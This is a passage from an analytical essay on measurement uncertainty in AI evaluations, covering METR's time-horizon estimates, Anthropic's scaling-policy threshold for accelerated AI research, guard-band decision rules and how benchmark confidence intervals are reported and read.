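Few formal decisions depend on a single figure, which limits the harm an imprecise benchmark can do. But judgment can also be wrong. When its tests stopped being informative, Anthropic turned to a survey, whose errors are harder to estimate than a benchmark's, and an outside evaluator had to supply much of the missing evidence.

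### The time-horizon chart in public argument

The chart's public influence is much easier to find. Nguyen and Fithian report that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They also credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development before the idea became front-page news in the summer of 2026. The advocates they name include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and US senator Bernie Sanders.

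Nguyen and Fithian also presume that the chart has convinced many people that investments in AI will pay off. That is plausible, but they cite no investment decision that depended on the chart.

The researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped alert the world to climate change. The chart could play a similar role in politics, but it is less precise, because a time horizon is a statistical estimate, whereas instruments measure carbon dioxide directly.

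How much the measurement uncertainty matters depends on the argument. Someone who calls for a slowdown because AI systems are improving very quickly can rely on the long-run trend, but there is weaker evidence for the claim that progress suddenly accelerated in early 2026. Lee believes the chart, and the Opus 4.6 result in particular, did a lot to create that impression.

Forecasts are more sensitive because they need a starting point as well as a growth rate. Using METR's long-run doubling time of six or seven months, Lee projected in April 2026 that AI systems would complete month-long tasks (160 hours of work) in 2028. With a doubling time of 6.5 months, a forecast that starts from the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 reaches 160 hours in about February 2028. Starting from the upper end of the interval, 66 hours, moves that date to October 2026, and starting from the lower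 end, 5.3 hours, moves it to October 2028.

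## What should be done when a threshold lies inside the interval?

A threshold lies inside the interval when the evidence fits both a system that has crossed it and one that has not. Anthropic was in this position in autumn 2026. Its policy sets a threshold that is reached when AI progress becomes twice as fast as before. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or three times.

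### What the policy counts as crossing

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company crosses the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace its whole research staff, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". The dispute is about acceleration, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
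2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. A company at double the rate would therefore improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in one year.

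### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves.

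Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (roughly 1.3 to 3) | All the evidence, with no stated probability |
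| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| AECI, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions, for example about task difficulty |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | – |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval ("CI"). But METR only wrote that figures near either end would not surprise it, and people are rarely surprised by something that happens one time in ten. Only the range from 1.5 to 2.8 has a stated level. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that interval does not account for the choice of models in the fit, and METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

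METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most but not all of the team agreed that the pace had roughly doubled.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models.

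In informal Slack polls, staff also said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it is closer to a twofold pace of progress than it looks. Suppose computing power keeps growing threefold a year, as in the policy's example. To reach an 81-fold gain in one year, algorithms must then improve 27-fold, which is normally three years' progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes roughly 3² = 9 times the labour. She estimates that about ten times is needed today, because easy discoveries run out faster.

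The same arithmetic shows that the polls leave the overall pace very uncertain. If staff really are 12 times as productive, the overall pace is about 2.2 times the old one, but if they are only four times as productive, it is 1.5 times. A threefold overestimate is quite possible, since METR's earlier trial found that developers could be wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

### Did METR measure the same thing?

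METR compared the current pace with the average over 19 months, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period, which gives a lower ratio. If Anthropic's fastest extended period without much help from AI was 20% faster than METR's average, a ratio of 2 would fall to about 1.7. METR cautions that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger.

Applying the policy also means estimating how fast progress would be now without AI. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 2 is due to AI, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2. Progress with AI is then again about 1.7 times as fast as without it (2 ÷ 1.2). On this reading, METR's central estimate is below the threshold even though AI caused most of the acceleration.

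The third condition, that acceleration will continue, is a forecast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

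### Seven readings in four months

Statements about the same threshold differed greatly between August and November. Most of those in the table come from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) and from Brinsa.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Had Anthropic crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | No, AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the report | Central estimate just below 2, but exceeding it "seems plausible" |
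| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly, by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra's essay | Apparently yes |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | Yes, based on what it expects from future models |

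Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version. She compared the public report with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Both views could be right, because Cotra was writing about a period that ended in October.

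Anthropic's last two statements are compatible as well. The report on Mythos 5.2 is about one model, while the prospectus relies on the policy's phrase "observe or expect". Zinner argues that allowing expectations makes sense because an acceleration shows up in benchmark trends only after the research behind it is finished. But in the prospectus, Anthropic does not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't judge the forecast.

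Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development activity, systematic checks of the models' behaviour, stronger tests of safeguards and outside review of its published findings. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so alone. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, for example if it is clearly ahead of all competitors and cannot yet make that argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under an earlier version, the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

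### Two ways to be wrong

A company that takes precautions before it has crossed the threshold may lose revenue, computing power and staff time, and perhaps its lead over less careful competitors. If it has crossed the threshold and carries on as before, someone might steal a dangerous model, or AI systems might do research that no person understands well enough to check.

Precautions can delay a model's release by weeks. In November, Anthropic held back its newest model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Dario Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as keeping safety measures in step with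 development.

Let p be the probability that the company has crossed the threshold. C(early) is the cost of acting when it has not, and C(late) is the cost of failing to act when it has. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(early), because the precautions are wasted only if the company is still below the threshold. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C(late). Acting is therefore better when

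(1 − p) × C(early) < p × C(late)

which rearranges to

p > C(early) / (C(early) + C(late))

If acting too early and acting too late are equally bad, the company should act once the model is more likely than not to have crossed the threshold. If acting too late is nine times as bad, the company should act at any probability above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

C(late) should include only harm that the action would have prevented. If a precaution does nothing about theft, for example, C(late) should exclude the harm from a stolen model, however large.

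### The rule applied to METR's estimate

We can turn METR's range into a probability by assuming that 1.3 to 3 is a 95% interval and that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. We use a logarithmic scale because the quantity is a ratio, and on that scale an error by a given factor is the same size in either direction.

1. The midpoint on this scale is √(1.3 × 3), or about 1.975.
2. The standard error is ln(3/1.3) ÷ (2 × 1.96), or about 0.213.
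3. Assume a flat prior, which means that every value on the logarithmic scale was equally plausible before METR's work. For an estimate m, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is then Φ((ln m − ln 2)/0.213), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.
4. For m = 1.975, this gives about 48%.

With a cost ratio of nine, 48% is far above the required 10%, so the company should act. The lowest estimate that justifies action lies 1.28 standard errors below the threshold, because 10% of a normal distribution lies beyond that distance:

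2 × e^(−1.28 × 0.213) ≈ 1.52

So action starts at an estimate of about 1.5. The table gives the starting point for other cost ratios and for a measurement with half the error.

| C(late) ÷ C(early) | Probability needed | Action starts at | With half the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 2.63 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.22 | 1.56 |

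If acting late is worse than acting early, a more precise measurement lets the company wait longer before acting. If METR's range is an 80% interval, the measurement error is larger than assumed here, and a company that considers acting late nine times as bad as acting early would start acting at about 1.3.

Different precautions have different cost ratios, so a company can take some without taking all of them. Keeping better logs is cheap, and if their absence could be disastrous, the ratio might be 99. On the table's figures, the company should then start keeping them when the estimate reaches 1.22. Halting a large training run costs much more and might be justified only when the estimate reaches 2.

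The mismatch between METR's comparison and the policy's doesn't change the result when the ratio is nine. If the right central estimate is 1.67 and the error is the same, the probability of having crossed the threshold is about 20%, still twice the 10% that the rule requires.

### Guard bands

Engineers and inspectors have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies. In 2012, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published international guidance on it, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (JCGM 106), which separates the legal or technical limit from the measured value at which an inspector acts. The distance between the two is called a guard band.

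One of its examples is a speed limit of 100 km/h. If a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a fine only when the reading is about 107 km/h or higher. This guard band of 7 km/h protects drivers from unjust fines but lets some speeding drivers escape.

For a dangerous product, the margin usually goes on the other side. To protect the public, an inspector passes the product only if its measured value is safely inside the limit. JCGM 106 calls the danger of passing a bad product the consumer's risk, and the danger of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For an AI threshold, the public bears the consumer's risk and the company bears the producer's.

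| Rule | Action starts at | Chance of having crossed, just below that point | Who bears more of the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard band below the threshold | 1.52 | 10% | The company |
| No guard band | 2.00 | 50% | Shared |
| Guard band above the threshold | 2.63 | 90% | The public |

With METR's midpoint of 1.975, the company must act under the rule with the lower guard band and need not act under the other two. A policy that only sets the threshold at 2 therefore leaves open which rule applies. If the policy doesn't specify how to handle measurement error, the company may in practice wait for proof that it has crossed the threshold, which puts the risk on the public.

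The decision rule sets the width of the guard band. If missing a crossed threshold is nine times as bad as acting too early, the company should act once its estimate is within a factor of 1.31 of the threshold, or 1.15 if it halves the error in that estimate.

Early company policies used a somewhat different kind of safety buffer. Anthropic measured its original sixfold buffer in effective compute and planned tests after every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase and called for an "adequate safety buffer" without giving its size. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase, which shortens the gap between tests but is not itself a margin.

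These buffers mainly guard against progress between one test and the next. At the ninefold yearly improvement in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At double that pace it lasts about five, so the buffer has to grow as progress speeds up. A company also needs a guard band to cover the error in the measurement itself.

Anthropic replaced its buffer with a requirement to argue that models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The immaturity of evaluations was a fair objection to the number six, but a less reliable measurement calls for a wider margin. Without a number, the company had to decide case by case what "sufficiently far" meant.

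### When to measure again

Another measurement is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the costs build up evenly over a year, so that a year of needless precautions costs 1 unit and a year without necessary ones costs 9. Suppose also that a perfect measurement would take 11 weeks, as long as METR's assessment. Starting from a 48% chance of having crossed, the expected costs over the year are:

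| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Take no precautions all year | 4.3 |
| Wait 11 weeks, then follow the result | 0.9 |
| Take precautions all year | 0.5 |
| Take precautions for 11 weeks, then follow the result | 0.1 |

Waiting for the result before taking precautions is worse than taking them all year without it. Even a perfect measurement would have to arrive within about six weeks to be worth waiting for. The best plan is to take precautions now, measure while they are in place, and lift them if they prove unnecessary. This works for precautions a company can reverse, such as monitoring or a delayed release, but less well for those that are hard to undo.

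A new measurement is most valuable when the estimate is near the point where action starts. At an estimate of 1.52, acting and waiting all year both have an expected loss of 0.9, while waiting 11 weeks for a perfect result has an expected loss of 0.2. A company whose estimates are rising should therefore pay for a careful study as it approaches 1.5. By the time the estimate reaches 2, the study can still help the company decide when to stop, but it is no longer a good reason to delay action.

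Even if new data halved the error in METR's estimate, the chance that the decision would change would be only about one in four, on the same assumptions. Halving the error would also be hard, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues at METR warn in the title of their November analysis that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure."

More scores of the same kind would do little to narrow the range of 1.1 to 2.9, because it comes from the choice of analysis. Finding out why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included would help more. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Retesting the older models with better elicitation could show whether their scores were too low. If they were, Anthropic has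 accelerated less than the main estimate suggests.

### Nobody agrees on the costs

A ratio of nine is only an illustration. Someone who expects rapid AI progress to lead to catastrophe might choose 1,000, while someone who thinks the greater danger is a less careful competitor taking the lead might choose a number below one. Anthropic takes the second concern seriously, arguing in its policy that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

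The rule can't settle that dispute, but it shows when the dispute affects the decision. If there is a 48% chance that the threshold has been crossed, acting is better whenever C(late) is more than about 1.1 times C(early), so people who would choose ratios of 2, 9 or 1,000 can all agree to act. If the estimate is 1.5, the chance is about 9%, and only people who would choose a ratio above ten would act.

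The ratio also depends on who chooses it. The company bears the losses from acting early, while much of the harm from acting late falls on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore pick a lower ratio and act later than the public would want. This is an argument for letting a regulator set the ratio, or at least for requiring companies to publish theirs.

### A different prior can reverse the decision

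The flat prior is convenient, but few people who follow AI held one. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Suppose someone starts with a best guess of 1.25, with the same standard error that METR's range implies for the new estimate. Combining this guess with the new estimate gives about 1.57, and the chance that the threshold has been crossed falls from 48% to between 5% and 6%. With a cost ratio of nine, this person should wait. If the standard error of the first guess were twice as large, the chance would be about 29%, and the same person should act.

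There is no neutral prior that would avoid this problem. But a prior of 1.25 held with that much confidence needs evidence to support it, and by November it had less than before. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimates in earlier 2026 documents were at least 1.5 and about 1.7, and METR calculated that one indicator in the private August report implied 1.97. These figures share data, so they do not independently confirm each other, but they make 1.25 harder to justify. A company could also publish its prior before the measurement, so that nobody can choose one afterwards to suit the decision.

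### Wide margins and false alarms

If action starts at 1.52, a company will sometimes act when it is far below the threshold. If the true ratio were 1.3, an estimate with METR's error would exceed 1.52 about 23% of the time. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. With four assessments a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 65% if the errors were independent. Successive assessments would probably share some errors, so repeated alarms would be less likely to be independent and harder to correct.

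Starting at 2 would reduce the false alarm rate to about 2% per assessment. But a company with a true ratio of 2.5 would miss the crossing about 15% of the time, compared with 1% if it started at 1.52.

C(early) already includes the direct losses from false alarms, but not the damage to credibility, since staff and the public may stop taking warnings seriously after several turn out to be wrong. Better measurement would make false alarms much rarer. With half the error, action starts at 1.74, and a true ratio of 1.3 triggers it only about 0.3% of the time. Until measurement improves, companies can limit the damage by starting with small, reversible precautions. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding requirements.

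### Vague wording and convenient readings

Applying the rule requires estimating the probability that the threshold has been crossed, which depends on what counts as crossing it. Anthropic has had trouble defining this. In April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear language, it published a clearer definition of doubling the rate of progress. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude a case in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is constant or slowing.

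These changes may be honest clarifications, but a company that can choose between the average and the fastest earlier period, and between its own models and everyone's, can find a figure on either side of its preferred action point. The public August report described the speed-up as not yet a factor of 2, while METR considered "roughly two" more informative for an indicator at 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, so the disagreement was about the warning threshold.

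Anthropic later declared the threshold met, in November, when the evidence would have allowed it to keep saying "not yet". This counts against the view that the company was simply avoiding its own threshold. But it made the declaration in a prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks, and Zinner found no separate announcement.

A company can limit its ability to interpret results in its own favour by fixing in advance the comparison period, the models, the method of analysis and the estimate at which each precaution starts. An outside evaluator can then check the calculation. METR did much of this work at Anthropic, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, so the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence.

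## How much does reporting intervals help?

A company can allow for measurement error, with a guard band or otherwise, only if it knows how large the error is. Most benchmark papers don't report its size. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That percentage is somewhat uncertain because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Practice may also have improved since 2024.

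### What to report

Miller recommends printing the standard error in brackets under every score, along with the number of questions and, if the questions come in groups, the number of groups. Readers can use these figures to calculate the interval and check whether the evaluator corrected for clustering.

Publishing an interval is not enough if the method behind it is wrong. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models included intervals for many benchmarks, which was unusual in 2024. Miller argues that some were probably too narrow, because Meta treated questions about the same passage as independent. Others were probably too wide, because Meta used the pass-or-fail formula for tests that give partial credit.

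Miller also warns against setting a model's temperature to zero to get steadier scores. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test. The variance of a single answer's score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of question and 1/6 from randomness in the model's answers. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to pass or fail each question. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from the choice of question, so rerunning the test can't reduce it.

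Evaluators can also calculate in advance the smallest difference a test could detect. Under Miller's assumptions, they need about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time. In another of his examples, with 198 questions and one answer per question, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question lower it to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

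### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 74% on the same 200 questions. Their standard errors are 3.24 and 3.10 points. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.24² + 3.10²), or about 4.5 points, and the 95% interval around B's 4-point lead would be plus or minus 8.8 points.

Because they answered the same questions, an evaluator can subtract the variation they share:

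standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. With r = 0.6, the standard error falls to 2.8 points, and B's lead is 4 points, give or take 5.6. The gain in precision requires only keeping the results for each question.

A correlation of 0.6 means that both models pass about 128 questions and both fail about 40. Only the other 32 help to tell the models apart, and B alone passes about 20 of those while A alone passes about 12. A fair coin tossed 32 times would give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

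The choice of method decides how large a lead has to be before it counts as statistically significant:

| Method | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| Wait until the two separate intervals no longer overlap | 12.4 points |
| Treat the results as independent | 8.8 points |
| Compare question by question | 5.6 points |

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to report scores, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. This rule protects against false claims, but in this example it would also rule out leads twice as large as the paired comparison needs to show a difference.

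Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how a comparison without error bars can mislead. Dreadnought leads by about three points on a programming test and on a multilingual maths test, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a third test. The third test has 5,000 questions, and Galleon's lead on it is the only one of the three that is statistically significant. Without error bars, Dreadnought seems to win two to one.

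The interval for B's lead over A runs from −1.6 to +9.6 points, so it includes zero. With a flat prior, there is still about a 92% chance that B is better at questions like these, so a buyer choosing between two equally priced models should pick B. A developer who wants to announce an improvement needs stronger evidence. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true four-point lead, the developer would need about 790 questions with a paired comparison, or nearly 2,000 with independent samples.

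### Small tests

The standard formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and so assumes a fairly large sample, but the most demanding tests are often small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a maths competition with 15 problems and a machine learning benchmark with 75 tasks.

In a simulation of 80,000 small evaluations with known true success rates, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time when evaluations had 100 questions, and less often when they had fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which METR uses, were also too narrow on small samples.

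The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If a model passes 19 of 20 tasks, the standard interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. If it passes all 20, the standard error is zero. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench would therefore get a zero-width error bar, however few tasks the test had.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, a formula designed for success rates. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every success rate is equally plausible. After s passes in n tasks, this method gives the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 19 passes out of 20, both methods give about 76% to 99%.

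Accurate intervals are harder to compute when questions are grouped. In the simulations, Miller's correction for clustering still gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every sample size. On large benchmarks, Miller's methods and those of Bowyer and colleagues give nearly the same answer.

### Modelling the questions

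A simple average ignores that some questions are harder than others. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) uses the results of 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Its intervals are often narrower than those from a simple average, but they depend on more assumptions, which evaluators should disclose and check.

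Evaluators also have to say whether they are estimating accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider pool of similar ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that two models could differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider pool. A headline that one model "beats" another could therefore be right about the benchmark but unproven for the wider pool.

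The method can also show whether money is better spent on reruns or new questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about penguin tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on the same fallacy question varied more from run to run, so reruns are more useful for that set. The penguin questions differed more from each other, so that set would gain more from new questions.

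Hierarchical Bayesian models, which the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software fits, go further by grouping questions into topics and topics into a benchmark. This helps when a topic has very few questions. FrontierMath has around 300 advanced problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. An AI model that solves both problems in a category scores 100% there, but two problems are too few to expect it to solve the next hundred. If it solves 40% of all problems, and the hierarchical model counts that overall rate as ten extra problems, four of them solved, the estimate for the category is (4 + 2) ÷ (10 + 2), or 50%.

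NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is draft guidance that evaluators can adopt voluntarily. It was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

### What a narrower interval costs

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many independent tasks, and tasks that need expert labelling are expensive. CUAD, a test of how well AI systems understand contracts, has 510 contracts that law students and lawyers labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. Halving the width of its interval would take another 1,530 contracts and, at the same price, another $6 million.

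Time horizons are even more expensive to measure, because a person has to do each task. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would accept such work, because they might have to leave their jobs.

The table gives the estimated cost of measuring a system's success rate on tasks of a given length. The estimates assume a true success rate of 50% and, for each task, three successful human attempts and three failed ones that take just as long.

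| 95% interval for the success rate | Independent tasks | Cost for 12-hour tasks | Cost for 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±22 points | 20 | $72,000 | $960,000 |
| ±10 points | 100 | $360,000 | $4.8 million |
| ±5 points | 400 | $1.4 million | $19.2 million |

These figures cover only the human attempts. METR would also have to write the tasks, check them and run the AI systems on them. An AI company could easily afford the middle row, but a non-profit might not be able to. Money also wouldn't solve the problem of time, because the 100 tasks of 160 hours would need 96,000 hours of skilled work, or 48 people working for a year.

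Evaluators who can't add more tasks can still get more information from the ones they have by publishing intervals for comparisons between models. Thomas Kwa says that, for METR, these are "a bit smaller" than the intervals for individual models. An interval for the ratio of Opus 4.6's horizon to GPT-5.2's would have directly addressed whether the record had doubled.

### Uncertain human times

An evaluator could include the uncertainty in human times, which METR's interval leaves out, by adding two steps to the bootstrap:

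1. Redraw the task families, tasks and attempts as usual.
2. Replace each task's human time with a random value from its plausible range, which is wider for an expert's guess than for a measured time.
3. Multiply all the times by one further random factor, to allow for errors that they share.
4. Fit the curve, record the horizon and repeat thousands of times.

The third step would account for most of the widening, since separate errors largely average out. The second step adds noise to times that are already noisy. In Barry's experiments, adding noise tended to raise the Opus 4.6 horizon, so the new interval could be wider and still be centred in the wrong place.

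A measurement-error model avoids this by treating the true human times as unknown and estimating them together with the success curve. If even strong systems fail a task with a recorded time of ten minutes, the model's estimate is that the task probably takes people longer. That estimate could be wrong, because some tasks are quick for people and hard for AI. The model needs to give the recorded time enough weight that the AI results don't determine the estimate on their own.

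The result also depends on the error distribution used in the model. Barry's noise correction used lognormal errors, but Korenblit, a data science student who built such a model from METR's public data, reports in a forum comment that people's times for the same task include more extreme values than a lognormal distribution would produce. A distribution with heavier tails predicted the times better, which suggests that the recorded times for a few tasks may be very far off. This is one unpublished analysis, but anyone with METR's data can repeat it.

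### "At least 16 hours"

When a result is outside the range a test can measure, an evaluator can decline to give an exact figure. METR did this for Mythos Preview, reporting "at least 16 hours", and forecasters then have to decide how to use that lower bound.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents are changing the software business, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with estimated horizons above 16 hours when fitting the trend. This keeps unreliable figures out of the trend but can bias it downwards. Suppose several models have true horizons of about 16 hours. The rule keeps only those whose estimates happen to be too low, so growth looks slower than it is. Statistical methods for censored data can include a model as "16 hours or more" without assigning it an exact value.

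The rule also uses only the point estimate, so it would keep Opus 4.6 despite that model's wide interval. The paper explains that its forecast bands reflect differences between the selected models and leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks. Most of METR's published uncertainty is therefore lost when someone uses the numbers to predict a date.

### How people received the Opus estimates

In December 2025, METR published the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 together with its interval. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, used the point estimate, but the article reported METR's view that the interval's upper end of more than 20 hours was probably noise from limited data.

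A month later, Kwa wrote that many people "overstate the precision of our time horizon measurements". But some readers took the uncertainty seriously and argued online that others were concluding too much from a single result.

The reaction to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was stronger. METR first reported 14.5 hours, with an interval that reached 98 hours. The newsletter Natural 20 quoted the upper end and pointed out that it was more than two working weeks, before turning to what it found "truly alarming", the doubling time of about four months. The interval gave the newsletter a larger number to quote instead of making the claim more cautious. Two weeks later METR corrected its regularisation mistake, and the upper end fell by a third, to 66 hours, without any new data.

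The Sky News report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (Coast FM, 2026) describes the mood as having gone "from feverish to panicked". It also discusses the uncertainty at length, quoting Joel Becker of METR as saying that staff were "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there" and warning that small changes to the tests could have changed the result.

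The report then overcorrected, concluding that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". If GPT-5.2 had a horizon of six hours and horizons kept doubling every seven months, the record two months later would have been about 7.3 hours. If we take METR's interval at face value and assume a flat prior and roughly normal errors on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Opus 4.6's horizon was below 7.3 hours is only about one in eight. Systematic errors could raise that chance, but a wide interval doesn't make all the values inside it equally likely.

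Presentation may be part of the problem. Lee notes that readers of METR's page saw the interval for Opus 4.6 when they moved the cursor over its dot. The dot is visible even in a screenshot. METR could make the result harder to reduce to "14.5 hours" by putting the uncertainty in the headline, for example by writing that its data are hard to reconcile with a horizon below five hours and can't establish an upper limit.

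### Do people use stated uncertainty?

The reactions to two results can't show how people generally respond to intervals. The experimental evidence is indirect because it mostly concerns the confidence an AI system attaches to a single prediction rather than the interval around a benchmark score.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which people saw an AI model's confidence in each prediction. This helped them judge when to trust the model, but was not enough to improve the decisions that people and the model made together. In a breast cancer experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that participants trusted the system less when it displayed low confidence than when it didn't display its confidence. High confidence raised trust slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

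If people respond to intervals in a similar way, evaluators who publish them may lose some trust to competitors who publish only a single score. That would be a reason for regulators or conference organisers to require intervals from everyone. But trusting a score less is useful only if it leads to a better decision, such as ordering another test before buying a system.

Nobody seems to have tested whether reporting intervals improves decisions based on capability evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for calculating intervals on small tests, raises the question of whether users would "still ignore uncertainty when making decisions" even with accurate statistics, but the researchers did not run a user study. A simple experiment would be to show procurement officers the same two scores, with or without an interval for the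 difference, and see whether those who saw the interval were less likely to pay extra for a meaningless lead.

### Precise and wrong

Intervals help most in preventing readers from mistaking chance variation for a real difference, such as when they treat a two-point lead as progress. They can also do harm if readers take a narrow interval as a sign that the score is right.

Suppose a system's true success rate is 70%, but faulty scoring raises the expected result to 73%. The table shows the effect of adding questions with the same scoring fault. The last column combines sampling error with the three-point bias.

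| Questions | Reported 95% interval | Chance that it contains 70% | Typical total error |
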